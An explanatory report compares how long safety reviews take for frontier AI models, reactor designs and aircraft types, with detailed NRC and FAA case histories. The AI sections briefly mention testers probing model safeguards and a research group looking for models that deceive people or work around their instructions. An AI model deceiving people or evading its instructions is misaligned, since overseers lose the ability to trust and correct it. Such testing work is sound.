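# Review Time for Frontier AI Models Compared with Reactor and Aircraft Certification

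## What a safety review is and how its length is measured

In a safety review, people outside the team that built a product examine it to decide whether it is safe enough to use. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews nuclear reactor designs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews aircraft designs. Both agencies have usually taken years to review a new design. Safety reviews of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they come out, began more recently. The reviewers are mostly small government teams and private groups, and they have often had a few weeks with a model before its launch, sometimes only days.

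Safety reviews of frontier AI models, reactors and aircraft are only partly the same job done at different speeds. People who argue about AI regulation usually compare them to claim that AI testers are far too rushed or that the older agencies are far too slow, and both criticisms assume the jobs are the same.

### What the reviewers look at

A company with a new reactor design can apply to the NRC for design certification. *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors* defines this as approval of a plant design, independent of any application to build or run a plant. The application consists largely of the company's own safety analysis of events such as a broken cooling pipe, a loss of outside power or an earthquake. NRC engineers check that analysis against the agency's regulations, whose legal standard is adequate protection of public health and safety. The burden of proof is on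 the applicant. If the analysis has a gap, the staff send a formal written question, called a request for additional information, and cannot finish the review until the company answers. The NRC issues the approval as a federal rule, so the public can also take part in the process.

The equivalent for aircraft is type certification, in which the FAA approves a design as meeting its airworthiness rules. For example, an airliner's structure must hold one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds without failing, and a full cabin must be able to empty within 90 seconds with half the exits out of use. The manufacturer has to show, by test or analysis, that the design meets every applicable rule, and the FAA has to agree. Under an arrangement called delegation, however, the FAA lets authorised employees of the manufacturer make many of the findings that a design complies.

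A trained AI model is much harder to inspect than a reactor or an aircraft. It is a very large file of numbers that a computer adjusted step by step while processing huge amounts of text and other data. No blueprint shows why the model does what it does, so testers mostly watch how it behaves. They give it tasks, such as finding a security hole in software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and record how well it does. They also try to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse dangerous requests. When people outside the product team do this before public release, it is usually called pre-deployment testing.

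The main official testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's technology department. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (The Decoder) reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations when it signed the last three of these agreements. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press) put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year in November 2026, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. By then CAISI had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the old name remains more familiar. The National Security Agency (NSA),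 the US signals-intelligence service, is also taking a key role in federal model testing, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Private organizations also test models when a developer gives them access. METR measures how long and complicated a task a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives people or works around its instructions, and SecureBio focuses on biological knowledge that could help someone cause an outbreak.

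None of these testers has anything like the airworthiness rules to apply. The nearest thing is usually the developer's own safety policy, which sets capability levels at which the company promises stronger precautions. No one has to prove to a regulator that the model is safe before it goes on sale. A reactor company that submits a thin analysis gets no certificate, so the applicant bears the consequences of an unfinished review. If a model's testers run out of time before finding anything, the developer can still launch, and the consequences fall on the people harmed by any problem the testers missed.

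### Who can refuse

The NRC and the FAA can withhold approval, and without it the product cannot go into normal service. Refusals are rare, but in January 2022 the NRC denied an application from Oklo, a California start-up, to build and run a small reactor, because the company had not supplied enough information. More often an application stalls. The NRC's list of design certifications, last updated in February 2025, contains seven certified designs, no refusals, two suspended applications (from AREVA and Mitsubishi) and a renewal request that Toshiba withdrew.

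CAISI, UK AISI and the private testers report findings, but so far none of them has had the power to block a release. UK AISI began in 2023 as a research body with no statutory power to do so. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio depend on the developer's cooperation, and the Associated Press noted that the big AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them. The central US government document is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models, and agencies may not read it as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), read the order the same way and warned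 that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

Events in the same month complicated this picture. On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that the government lifted the controls at the end of the month and that Anthropic announced Fable 5 would return on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but started with a small group of partners at the government's request. The wider launch followed only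 after what a news report, quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), called a "green light" from the administration.

The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary scheme is effectively a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had made much the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The label largely fits June and July 2026, and the GPT-5.6 episode in particular looks like a request for permission. But it describes the power of the White House and the Commerce Department's leadership, not that of the testers. The order against Fable 5 came after launch, under export-control law. Anthropic had not filed an application that the government could reject, and by the company's account the letter did not explain the problem it was supposed to fix. A reactor company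 that receives an adverse decision from the NRC knows which regulation it has failed to meet.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much pressure developers now face to take part in "voluntary" testing. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released the text in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

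As of early December 2026, safety reviews of frontier AI models in the United States were still voluntary. On 17 November Representative Josh Gottheimer called for making them mandatory, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill he had introduced a week earlier would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA and would generally let them deploy only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. It has not advanced beyond House committees. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Three days later the White House met the signatories of its voluntary AI accord, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according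 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired by the companies is a much weaker check than an agency that can refuse a certificate.

### Four measures of length

Suppose a developer tells an outside testing team about an upcoming model on Monday 2 March and sends a description of it. One member of the team spends ten hours reading the description and planning. The team's accounts start working on the morning of Tuesday 17 March. Findings are due on the morning of Friday 20 March, and the developer releases the model on Monday 23 March. Four testers work eight hours a day from Tuesday to Thursday. They need half a day to connect their tools to the model, a day to run the tests, and another day to read the results and write them up, and they have to finish each step before starting the next.

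A developer can announce that it worked with outside testers for three weeks while the testers complain that they had three days. Both statements are true because the company and the testers are measuring different periods. Neither statement includes two other relevant quantities.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Review duration | Calendar time from the submission of an application to the decision, with both end points stated | 21 days, from first notice to release |
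| Testing window | Days from the tester's first working access to the date when findings are due | 3 days |
| Reviewer hours | Working hours that the reviewing body's staff and contractors spend on the review | 106 hours |
| Critical path | The longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the shortest possible duration | 2.5 days |

The first row applies only loosely to AI, because an AI developer files no application and waits for no decision. The nearest equivalents are first notice and release. People most often leave out the critical path row, which matters for any proposal to speed up reviews by hiring. With eight testers instead of four, the team in the example could run twice as many tests at once, but set-up, testing and reading, done in sequence, would still take two and a half days. No number of extra testers would have let the team finish in one day.

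Many loose comparisons mix different measures of length. When three days with a model are compared with several years for a reactor, the three days are a testing window and the years are a review duration. The years include time when the agency's staff are waiting for the company to answer a question or working on something else. They can also leave out much of the work, which may happen during pre-application engagement, the meetings and partial reviews that take place before the company formally files and the review period begins. The end point also varies. The NRC's list of applications gives one reactor renewal the status "Staff Safety Review Complete", which marks the end of the engineers' work, while a certification exists only once the Commission has issued the rule.

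### Where the comparison is weak

Even when their lengths are measured the same way, the three reviews differ in how settled the product is. An aircraft or reactor design has largely settled by the time the agency approves it. Engineers may change it during the review, sometimes a lot, but the approval covers a definite set of drawings and documents. A model can change until the day of launch. Testers may be working on a checkpoint, a version saved during training, while the developer keeps training the model or adds new filters, so a finding that is correct for the tested version may be wrong for the one customers get. Some of the difference between tested and released versions is deliberate. Developers give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, The Decoder reported, and a model that refuses less lets testers see more of what it can do. The product can also change after launch. When Fable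 5 returned in July, Anthropic had arranged for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to fall back to a different model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE.

Reactor and aircraft reviewers also have a fairly good idea of what they are looking for. Their rules on broken pipes and cracked metal are based on decades of accidents and near misses, while AI testers are still developing their tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks on their own) behave, even on a simple task like booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking went through can miss a serious mistake along the way. The June executive order gave federal agencies 60 days to decide, in a classified process, how much cyber ability makes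 a model a "covered frontier model".

This contrast is a matter of degree, though. The FAA writes special conditions for new features that its rules do not cover, and the NRC wrote most of its detailed guidance for water-cooled reactors, so reviewers of an unusual design also have less precedent to rely on.

The harms are harder to compare. A plane crash or a reactor accident starts in one place, with a particular machine. A model can do damage while working exactly as its developer intended, because somebody uses it to break into a computer network. The Center for American Progress, summarising the 2026 International AI Safety Report, lists such misuse alongside malfunctions and society-wide effects such as mass job losses, which a test of hacking skill does not measure. On the other hand, a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off abruptly, as Anthropic did in June,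 while a reactor operator cannot undo a meltdown. That is a reasonable argument for doing less before launch and more after it. But switching a model off does not reverse harm that has already happened, and if a developer has published the model's underlying files, nobody can recall the copies.

So some gap in review time would remain even if every agency and company had all the staff it wanted and was in no hurry. Review times alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the work itself and how much from choices that governments and developers could make differently.

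## How the NRC spends years on a reactor design

The NRC plans to spend two months checking an application for a large reactor design, 42 months on the safety review, and about a year on the rulemaking that gives the approval legal force. Part of the rulemaking can overlap with the safety review. NRC staff set these goals in a 2016 report, *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*. By then the agency had certified five designs and a major amendment to one of them. The quickest of these took 46 months from application to rule, and the slowest took 109.

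### From application to rule

Most steps of a certification depend on an earlier one. The table below lists the steps in order, with completion dates for the US600, a small reactor from the American company NuScale. The dates come from the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*.

| Step | What it produces | What it waits for | Done for NuScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance review | A decision to take the application or send it back | An application | March 2017 |
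| Phase 1 | A preliminary safety evaluation and written questions | Reviewers in every technical field | April 2018 |
| Phase 2 | A safety evaluation that lists open items | The company's answers | July 2019 |
| Phase 3 | Advisory committee's comments on that draft | The Phase 2 draft | July 2019 |
| Phase 4 | A safety evaluation with no open items | The company's fixes, analyses and tests | December 2019 |
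| Phase 5 | Advisory committee's verdict on the design | The Phase 4 draft | July 2020 |
| Phase 6 | The final safety evaluation | The committee's verdict | August 2020 |
| Rulemaking | A federal rule that certifies the design | Resolution of all safety issues, then public comment | After August 2020 |

In the acceptance review, staff decide whether the application is complete enough to work on. For years they accepted anything with enough information to begin a review. They acknowledged in the NRC's *New Reactor Licensing Process Lessons Learned Review* (2013) that some of the applications they accepted had so many gaps that they could not set a schedule, and that this had made reviews longer. The staff now want enough information to conduct the whole review. In December 2013 they applied that standard to the application for the APR1400, a South Korean design, and turned it away. The company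 submitted a better one a year later.

Once the safety review starts, specialists in fields such as earthquake resistance, electrical systems and accident analysis work on separate chapters at the same time. When they cannot reach a conclusion, they send the company a request for additional information. NRC planners used to assume that an answer would take 30 days, but some answers need a new test or a new computer model, and by 2016 the NRC had decided that 30 days was unrealistic as an average. An inadequate answer brings another round of questions on the same point. Reviewers can work on other projects while they wait, so a month's wait may add a month to the review but very few hours of staff work.

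Audits can replace some of these exchanges. In an audit, NRC engineers review, often in an electronic reading room, calculations and test records that the company has not formally filed, so that they know what it must file to support a safety finding. NuScale provided more than 2 million pages for audits in addition to its application of over 12,000 pages, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. NRC staff concluded in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) that they had sometimes sent NuScale formal questions when they should have done an audit first.

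The staff also check important results with their own calculations, called confirmatory analysis. For example, before General Electric applied for approval of its ESBWR design, the staff began extending TRACE, the NRC's own coolant-flow program, to model the reactor's unusual safety features. For Westinghouse's AP600, the first design to rely on gravity and other natural forces for emergency cooling, the agency also ran more independent tests than it had for earlier designs.

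The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of experts independent of the NRC staff. NRC regulations require it to report on the safety aspects of every application for certification. It reads the staff's evaluation once with the open items listed and again after the staff have closed them.

After the technical work, the NRC proposes a rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. The agency used to allow two years for this rulemaking, but in 2009 it cut the planned time to just over a year, partly by starting as soon as staff had settled the last safety issue at the end of Phase 4. A company that does not want to wait for the rule can ask for a standard design approval, as NuScale did in July 2020. NuScale had the approval by 11 September, according to the NRC's *Design Certification* page.

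### Durations and fees

The step durations below come from the NRC's 2016 report, except for NuScale's, which are derived from the agency's schedule page. The totals run from application to certification and are often smaller than the sum of the steps, because rulemaking can begin before the safety review ends.

| Design | Applied | Acceptance (months) | Safety review (months) | Rulemaking (months) | Total (months) |
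|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | March 1989 | 36 | 61 | 34 | 98 |
| System 80+ | March 1989 | 26 | 39 | 33 | 98 |
| AP600 | June 1992 | 6 | 69 | 15 | 90 |
| AP1000 | March 2002 | 3 | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| AP1000 amendment | May 2007 | 8 | 43 | 17 | 55 |
| ESBWR | August 2005 | 4 | 63 | 43 | 109 |
| APR1400 (plan) | December 2014 | 2 | 42 | 13 | 52 |
| NuScale US600 | December 2016 | 3 | 41 | later | 44 to final safety evaluation |

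The AP1000 review was much quicker than the others largely because the design was an enlarged AP600, so reviewers could reuse many of their earlier findings. The ABWR's total depends on the starting date. General Electric submitted that application in pieces from September 1987, and the review took 9.6 years counting from the first piece, instead of just over eight. The APR1400 and the US600 were both later certified. World Nuclear News listed the APR1400 as certified when NuScale's safety review ended, and CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, shows the US600's certification as an appendix to Part 52.

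These review durations include delays caused by the applicant. In 2016 the NRC staff said they would start reporting two figures, the NRC's own duration and the total. If a company asked for a one-year pause in a 42-month review, they would report 42 months for the NRC and 54 in total. That would make the agency look faster without changing how long anyone waited, but it would also make it easier to see who had caused a delay.

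Fees give a rough idea of how much work the NRC did. The figures below include fees for talks before the application. They come from *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, which took them from a letter the NRC's chairman sent to a senator in 2015.

| Design | Fees, $ million at the time | Fees, $ million in 2017 prices | Status in 2018 |
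|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 18.8 | 32.1 | Certified |
| System 80+ | 14.1 | 24.1 | Certified |
| AP600 | 26.4 | 41.0 | Certified |
| AP1000 with amendment | 45.3 | 55.4 | Certified |
| ESBWR | 68.2 | 78.4 | Certified |
| US EPR | 82.6 | 90.6 | Suspended |
| US-APWR | 86.5 (to April 2015) | 94.8 | Unfinished |

NEI says the cost of a review has risen more than fourfold since the late 1990s, and that staff now ask for more detail than they need to judge safety. The increase is slightly less than fourfold in NEI's own figures, even between the cheapest certified design and the most expensive unfinished one. It is a little over threefold between the System 80+ and the ESBWR, both of which were certified. The applicants in the two most expensive reviews also had the most trouble finishing their designs, so the fees alone can't show that the NRC became more demanding.

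NuScale expected to pay $55 million to $65 million in fees for the review and rulemaking, which NEI thought too much for a design with a third as many safety systems as a large reactor. The fees were a small part of the cost of certification. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour developing the information for its application.

NRC staff hours are harder to establish. The NRC admitted in its 2022 report that it had not routinely estimated or managed the resources for earlier reviews. It gave NuScale a schedule but no estimate of the effort required, and did not notice soon enough when it exceeded its internal estimates. NEI used fees as the best available measure of staff time.

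### Where the time went

Almost every long review involves late design changes. Westinghouse was amending its AP1000 certification while builders in China were already constructing the reactor, and problems at the sites led to further design changes. Partway through the US-APWR review, Mitsubishi changed its method of calculating earthquake effects. The staff had to review the new method, and the change eventually led to a different plant layout. Of Mitsubishi's 163 technical reports, 116 arrived after the first year of the review. A design change can also make reviewers reopen finished chapters because, for example, a new building layout affects the pipes and cables inside.

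Companies often answered questions slowly because they had not finished the experiments the questions were about. Mitsubishi also needed its engineers to help restart Japan's reactors after the Fukushima accident, and in late 2013 it told the NRC that it would slow down the American review.

The agency caused some of the delay itself. It had not budgeted for the US-APWR review, which started slowly behind other applications. Reviewers also had to split their time between the AP1000 amendment and applications to build plants of the same type. Hiring could have shortened these delays more directly than the others.

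The NRC's commissioners had to settle policy disputes. The AP600 relied on natural forces in an emergency but kept ordinary pumps as a backup, and the existing rules did not specify how strictly to regulate those pumps. The commissioners approved an approach in June 1995, three years after Westinghouse applied. Later, the NRC delayed its acceptance review of the AP1000 amendment until it had finished rewriting the regulations.

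The ESBWR took the longest to certify and had most of these problems. In October 2006, less than a year after accepting the application, the NRC moved the review to a new office, and many of the reviewers changed. New regulations and guidance in 2007 raised expectations of what a complete application should contain. The staff then sent General Electric and its partner Hitachi a large batch of questions in a short time, and both the staff and the companies struggled to process the answers. Potential customers asked for changes to make the plant easier to build and maintain, so the staff had to review some sections again.

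In late 2011, after the main safety review, the staff raised one more question about the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam on its way to the turbine. Existing plants had had problems with their dryers after raising their power output. The company had to supply more information, and the final approval came in September 2014. That probably explains much of the 43 months in the rulemaking column. The delay was expensive, but the NRC was acting on evidence from working reactors that nobody had when General Electric applied in 2005.

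The NRC and NEI each have reasons to blame the other. In 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that the NRC's chairman had asked to investigate, found no evidence that either the agency or the industry had needlessly delayed reviews. But much of the ESBWR and US-APWR trouble came later, so the finding covers only part of the record.

### A design that nobody could show to be safe

The French company AREVA applied for certification of its US EPR in December 2007. The reactor had four separate sets of emergency cooling equipment. AREVA presented it as an improvement on existing plants and said it would need no new tests or research. The main problem was the digital control system, the computers that monitor the plant and start its safety equipment. Regulators want the system's parts to be independent, so that a fault in one cannot spread to the others. They also want diversity, so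 that a single software error cannot disable every means of protecting the reactor.

In July 2013, after several attempts to settle the issue, the staff told AREVA that it had not demonstrated enough of either. They also said that the controls were more complex than their safety jobs required, and that this was the main reason AREVA could not make its case. Regulators from Finland, France, China and elsewhere, who shared notes on the EPR through an international working group, had found the same weakness and published a joint position on the controls in March 2011.

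AREVA also kept revising its safety analysis, so reviewers had to go back over sections they had already checked. The NRC sent six revised schedules in five years. It tried letting AREVA submit draft answers for comment before the formal ones, but this gave the staff more work and did not settle the outstanding issues any faster. In late 2013 AREVA asked the staff to concentrate on the chapters closest to completion, and promised to freeze the design in those areas. Staff had finished some of these by late 2014, when AREVA pointed out that the chapters contained outdated information.

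In February 2015 AREVA asked the NRC to suspend the review, which had lasted more than seven years and cost $82.6 million in fees. AREVA was short of money for the project, and it had not met the requirement to prove that the controls were safe. The NRC never ruled that the reactor was unsafe. More reviewers would not have resolved the problem with the controls, because the staff had already reached their conclusion and were waiting for AREVA to respond with a simpler design or better evidence.

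### NuScale's 42 months

NuScale's US600 would put up to 12 small reactors, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, in a shared pool of water below ground. Cooling water circulates without pumps, and the safety systems work without electric power. NuScale talked with the NRC for eight years before applying. The agency accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its final safety evaluation in August 2020, 11 days ahead of its 42-month target.

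NuScale's application was far from finished when it reached the NRC. The company had not completed the piping design and did the calculations while the staff reviewed the rest. The NRC kept a list of "highly challenging issues", which grew to 29. NuScale asked for 60 days to answer each question instead of the usual 30, and met that limit about 70 percent of the time. Many of the late answers concerned issues on the list.

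One of these was the five emergency valves, which open in an accident so that steam can leave the reactor vessel, condense in the steel containment around it and return to cool the core. A small block valve is meant to prevent the main valves from opening by mistake. NuScale had left the block valve out of the design it described in early meetings with the NRC, and had no test results for it when it applied. Testing during the review led to numerous changes, and both sides spent far more time on the valves than they had planned.

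The ACRS worried that a block valve might stick shut and stop the emergency cooling from starting. Later tests showed that a spring would open the main valve once the pressure inside and outside the reactor vessel evened out. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), the committee accepted the modified valves but still wanted to review the tests of how they would hold up after long use.

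### Who found the boron problem

Operators dissolve boron in a reactor's cooling water because it absorbs neutrons, which restrains the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into water with almost none. In an accident at a NuScale reactor, this diluted water could collect in the downcomer, the space where water flows down to the bottom of the core. If enough of it then entered the core at once, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

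NRC staff were the first to question whether diluted water could reach the core. NuScale had claimed that no mechanism existed to push a large amount of it there. In written question 8930, the staff replied that water condensing in the containment could flow back into the reactor during long-term cooling. NuScale answered in September 2018 and replaced its answer in July 2019 and again in November 2019, according to its *ECCS Setpoint and Riser Design Change Impact*. This exchange mainly concerned what would happen after the emergency valves opened.

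The ACRS recognised that the period before the valves opened was dangerous. After its first reading of the staff's evaluation, the committee was still due to receive briefings on boron dilution. For its second reading it chose five subjects that ran across several chapters, including boron dilution, according to ACRS slides. The staff had meanwhile completed an evaluation with no open items on 12 December 2019. The committee raised the problem at a meeting on 18 February 2020, according to *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020). Nine days later NuScale wrote an internal report on its own mistake. The NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* confirms that the report followed ACRS meetings about diluted water in the downcomer.

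NuScale changed the conditions that open the emergency valves and added holes in the riser, the channel above the core, so that boron could mix into the downcomer. The late redesign moved the end of Phase 5 from 23 June to 31 July. ACRS member Jose March-Leuba objected to the fix in April because ten valves would have to work without fail, Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reported. On 1 June the committee wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on the reactor's safety until NuScale resolved the boron issue, according to the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020).

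The holes stopped helping once the emergency valves opened, because the water level then dropped below the holes. On 3 June the committee asked what would happen if operators pumped water in after that point while trying to recover the plant. Preliminary calculations by Shanlai Lu, an NRC reviewer, and his colleagues suggested that one recovery action could fill the core with diluted water in less than a minute and cause severe damage. Lu put the chance of core damage from such events at between about one in 30,000 and one in 3 million per year, and formally refused to agree to the relevant parts of the safety evaluation.

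Lu's supervisor overruled him. The supervisor argued that operators would have to take several deliberate wrong steps to start the pumps, so the case did not belong in the accident analysis that the regulations require. The risk assessment covered operator mistakes separately, and the NRC's research office had judged the worst combination of circumstances highly unlikely. The supervisor's argument is a reasonable reading of the regulations, but it is less reassuring about the plant's safety, because operators trying to restore normal cooling might well take several wrong steps deliberately, believing they were right.

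On 29 July the ACRS advised the NRC to issue the final safety evaluation, but it too had reservations. It wanted stronger evidence that operators could recover the plant safely, and it asked to see the recovery plan when a company applied to build a US600. In October, after the staff replied, the ACRS recorded that it disagreed with the response to three of its boron recommendations. The approval also left three other subjects open for future builders: the design of a shielding wall, possible leaks from a gas-monitoring system, and the strength of the steam generator's tubes.

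If the review had ended in December 2019, when the staff finished their own evaluation, it would have missed the main boron problem. The NRC could have caught it later while reviewing an application to build a plant, but by then NuScale might have been selling a certified design with the flaw.

A review shorter than 42 months could probably have caught the flaw if it had started from a complete application and kept the committee's second reading. The committee found the flaw roughly two months into that reading, by following one danger through the whole design instead of going chapter by chapter. Staff and committee members might have done this much earlier if NuScale had applied with a finished design and a settled boron analysis, but NuScale was still rewriting that analysis in November 2019. Shortening the review with the same application would probably have left no time for the second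 reading. Even the actual schedule left less than three months between the committee's question about operators and the final safety evaluation, and the NRC approved the design before anyone had written the recovery procedures.

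## How the FAA spends years on a new aircraft type

The FAA cannot finish reviewing a new aircraft type until the manufacturer has built and flown several aircraft, because much of the evidence comes from flight tests. The NRC, by contrast, can certify a reactor design before anyone builds it. Boeing applied for a type certificate for its 787 airliner in March 2003, and the FAA issued it in August 2011. The first 787 flew in December 2009 (WBUR, 2013), about 81 months into the 101-month review.

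### From application to certificate

The FAA encourages manufacturers to meet its staff well before they apply, so that the staff learn about the design and the manufacturer learns which rules matter. After a manufacturer applies, the FAA sets the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. The list contains the airworthiness rules in force on the day of application and any special conditions for new features.

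The FAA puts special conditions out for public comment, like other federal rules, and can take years to issue them. Boeing chose lithium-ion batteries for the 787, but the FAA's battery standard covered only the older nickel-cadmium and lead-acid types. According to the FAA's testimony in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned From the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013), agency staff studied the research on lithium batteries and published proposed conditions on 30 April 2007. The final conditions took effect that November, more than four and a half years after Boeing applied for certification. The wait may not have delayed the aircraft, which was still two years from its first flight.

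The FAA and the manufacturer track unsettled questions in issue papers, each of which records a technical, legal or administrative problem and how the two sides resolved it. Certifying the 787 took 150 issue papers.

The two sides also agree on a certification plan and a first schedule. The plan sets out the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule. This could be by calculation, laboratory test, inspection or flight. Agreeing on the method first is worth some delay, because a manufacturer that runs an expensive test in a way the FAA does not accept may have to run it again.

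Flight tests cannot check some requirements. Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see* (2026) describes analysing failures so rare that they would happen once in a billion flight hours. All the 737s ever built have flown about 482 million hours in total, so no test programme could measure such a rate. Boeing's engineers estimate it with models and calculations, in documents of up to 15,000 pages each.

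Meanwhile the manufacturer tests components, then whole systems, then complete aircraft. FAA staff or their delegates carry out conformity inspections to confirm that each test item matches the drawings, because a test of an item that does not match would be evidence about a different design. The manufacturer makes its own development flights before the certification flights, which FAA pilots and engineers join once the agency has issued a Type Inspection Authorization. The FAA may grant this authorization in phases as the design matures.

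If the FAA finds that the aircraft meets every rule, it issues the type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer needs a separate production certificate for the factory, which it can apply for at the same time. The FAA examines the company's quality controls, and the company becomes responsible for every part of the aircraft, including those it buys from suppliers. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. According to FAA testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the agency kept the job of issuing these certificates for new 787s, instead of leaving it to Boeing's staff, while it dealt with faulty joins in the aircraft's structure.

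A manufacturer can get some of these approvals at about the same time. The FAA approved the 737 MAX 10, the longest version of Boeing's narrow-body jet, for passenger service on 20 October 2026. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported that Boeing also had production approval and expected to start deliveries in 2027.

### When an application runs out

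An application to certify a large transport aircraft is valid for five years, or three years for other aircraft. The manufacturer can get longer only if it shows, when it applies, that design and testing will need more time. Under the FAA rule reproduced in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, a manufacturer that will miss the limit can either file a new application and meet the rules in force on the new date, or ask for an extension and meet the rules in force on a later date it chooses. For a large transport aircraft, that date must be no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate.

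Suppose a manufacturer applies on 1 June 2020 and expects a certificate on 1 June 2027. The application lapses on 1 June 2025. If the manufacturer files a new one that day, the aircraft has to meet the rules of June 2025. With an extension, the manufacturer can choose the rules in force on any date from 1 June 2022 onwards, so it will probably prefer the extension because it can use older rules. But if testing goes badly and the certificate slips to June 2028, the manufacturer has to move to the rules of June 2023 or later and show that the design meets anything that changed in between.

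The FAA amended its requirements for large transport aircraft more than 130 times between 1964 and 2013, or between two and three times a year. Many of those amendments would not affect a particular design, but a long delay can still create new work for the FAA and the manufacturer.

The 787 took more than eight years, so Boeing would have needed either a longer period agreed at the start or one of the two later options. The five-year limit is meant to stop a manufacturer from applying early, taking as long as it likes and getting approval under outdated rules. It does not require the FAA to decide within that time.

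### Who makes the findings

The manufacturer's authorised employees check most of the evidence on the FAA's behalf. They usually work in a company group that the FAA calls an Organization Designation Authorization. There were 79 of these groups in September 2019, according to the FAA deputy administrator's testimony, *FAA Aviation Certification* (Elwell, 2019). Each works from an FAA-approved procedures manual.

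Elwell divided certification into four stages: setting the certification basis, planning and standards, analysis and testing, and the final decision. He said the FAA delegated about 94 percent of the work in analysis and testing, mainly routine and lower-risk items, and did not delegate the other three stages. So a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA might find that a bracket is strong enough, but could not decide which strength rule applies or issue the certificate.

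The FAA also always writes special conditions itself and makes its own findings of equivalent safety. Such a finding lets a design depart from the wording of a rule if other features make it just as safe. For the rest of the work, FAA staff decide how closely to get involved based on how new a feature is, how much experience the manufacturer has and how far they trust its authorised employees.

Those employees are judging their own company's work. Mike Sinnett, the 787's chief engineer, told the House committee in 2013 that Boeing kept a "firewall" between them and the designers, and that managers who tried to influence them faced discipline. He also said that certification without delegation would take much longer and probably produce a worse aircraft, because the people who know each system best would not be making the findings. His point about expertise is plausible, but a firewall inside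 a company depends on the company's willingness to maintain it.

At a July 2019 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Oversight of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), Senator Jack Reed objected to a 2017 guide by the FAA and industry that described a move towards "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in manufacturers' compliance work. By then, two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Congress tightened the law on delegation in December 2020, so Elwell's figure of 94 percent, which describes the system that approved the MAX, may be too high for the current one.

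Because of delegation, the FAA's reviewer hours greatly understate the effort of checking an aircraft. They leave out the time of the manufacturer's authorised staff and the far larger effort of producing the evidence. The FAA's 110,000 hours on the MAX cannot be scaled up to a total of about 1.8 million by treating them as the remaining 6 percent. The 94 percent applies to only one of the four stages, while the FAA's hours cover all of them, and Elwell did not say whether he was counting hours or tasks.

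The FAA's part in test flights is also hard to measure. Elwell told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency had participated in 133 of the MAX's 297 test flights (Aviation Today, 2019). In September he testified that FAA engineers and pilots "flew or supported" 297. Both statements could be true if "supported" includes work on the ground, such as reviewing a test plan, but they give different impressions of how often an FAA employee was on board.

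### Calendar time and hours for three aircraft

| Aircraft | Application to certificate | Review duration | FAA hours | Flight testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 787 | March 2003 to August 2011 | 101 months | 200,000 | About 4,645 hours on six aircraft |
| 737 MAX | January 2012 to March 2017 | 62 months | 110,000 | 297 certification flights |
| 777X | No certificate by November 2026 | Unfinished, about seven years late | No final total | FAA allowed phase 4B, part of the fourth of five phases, by mid-2026 |

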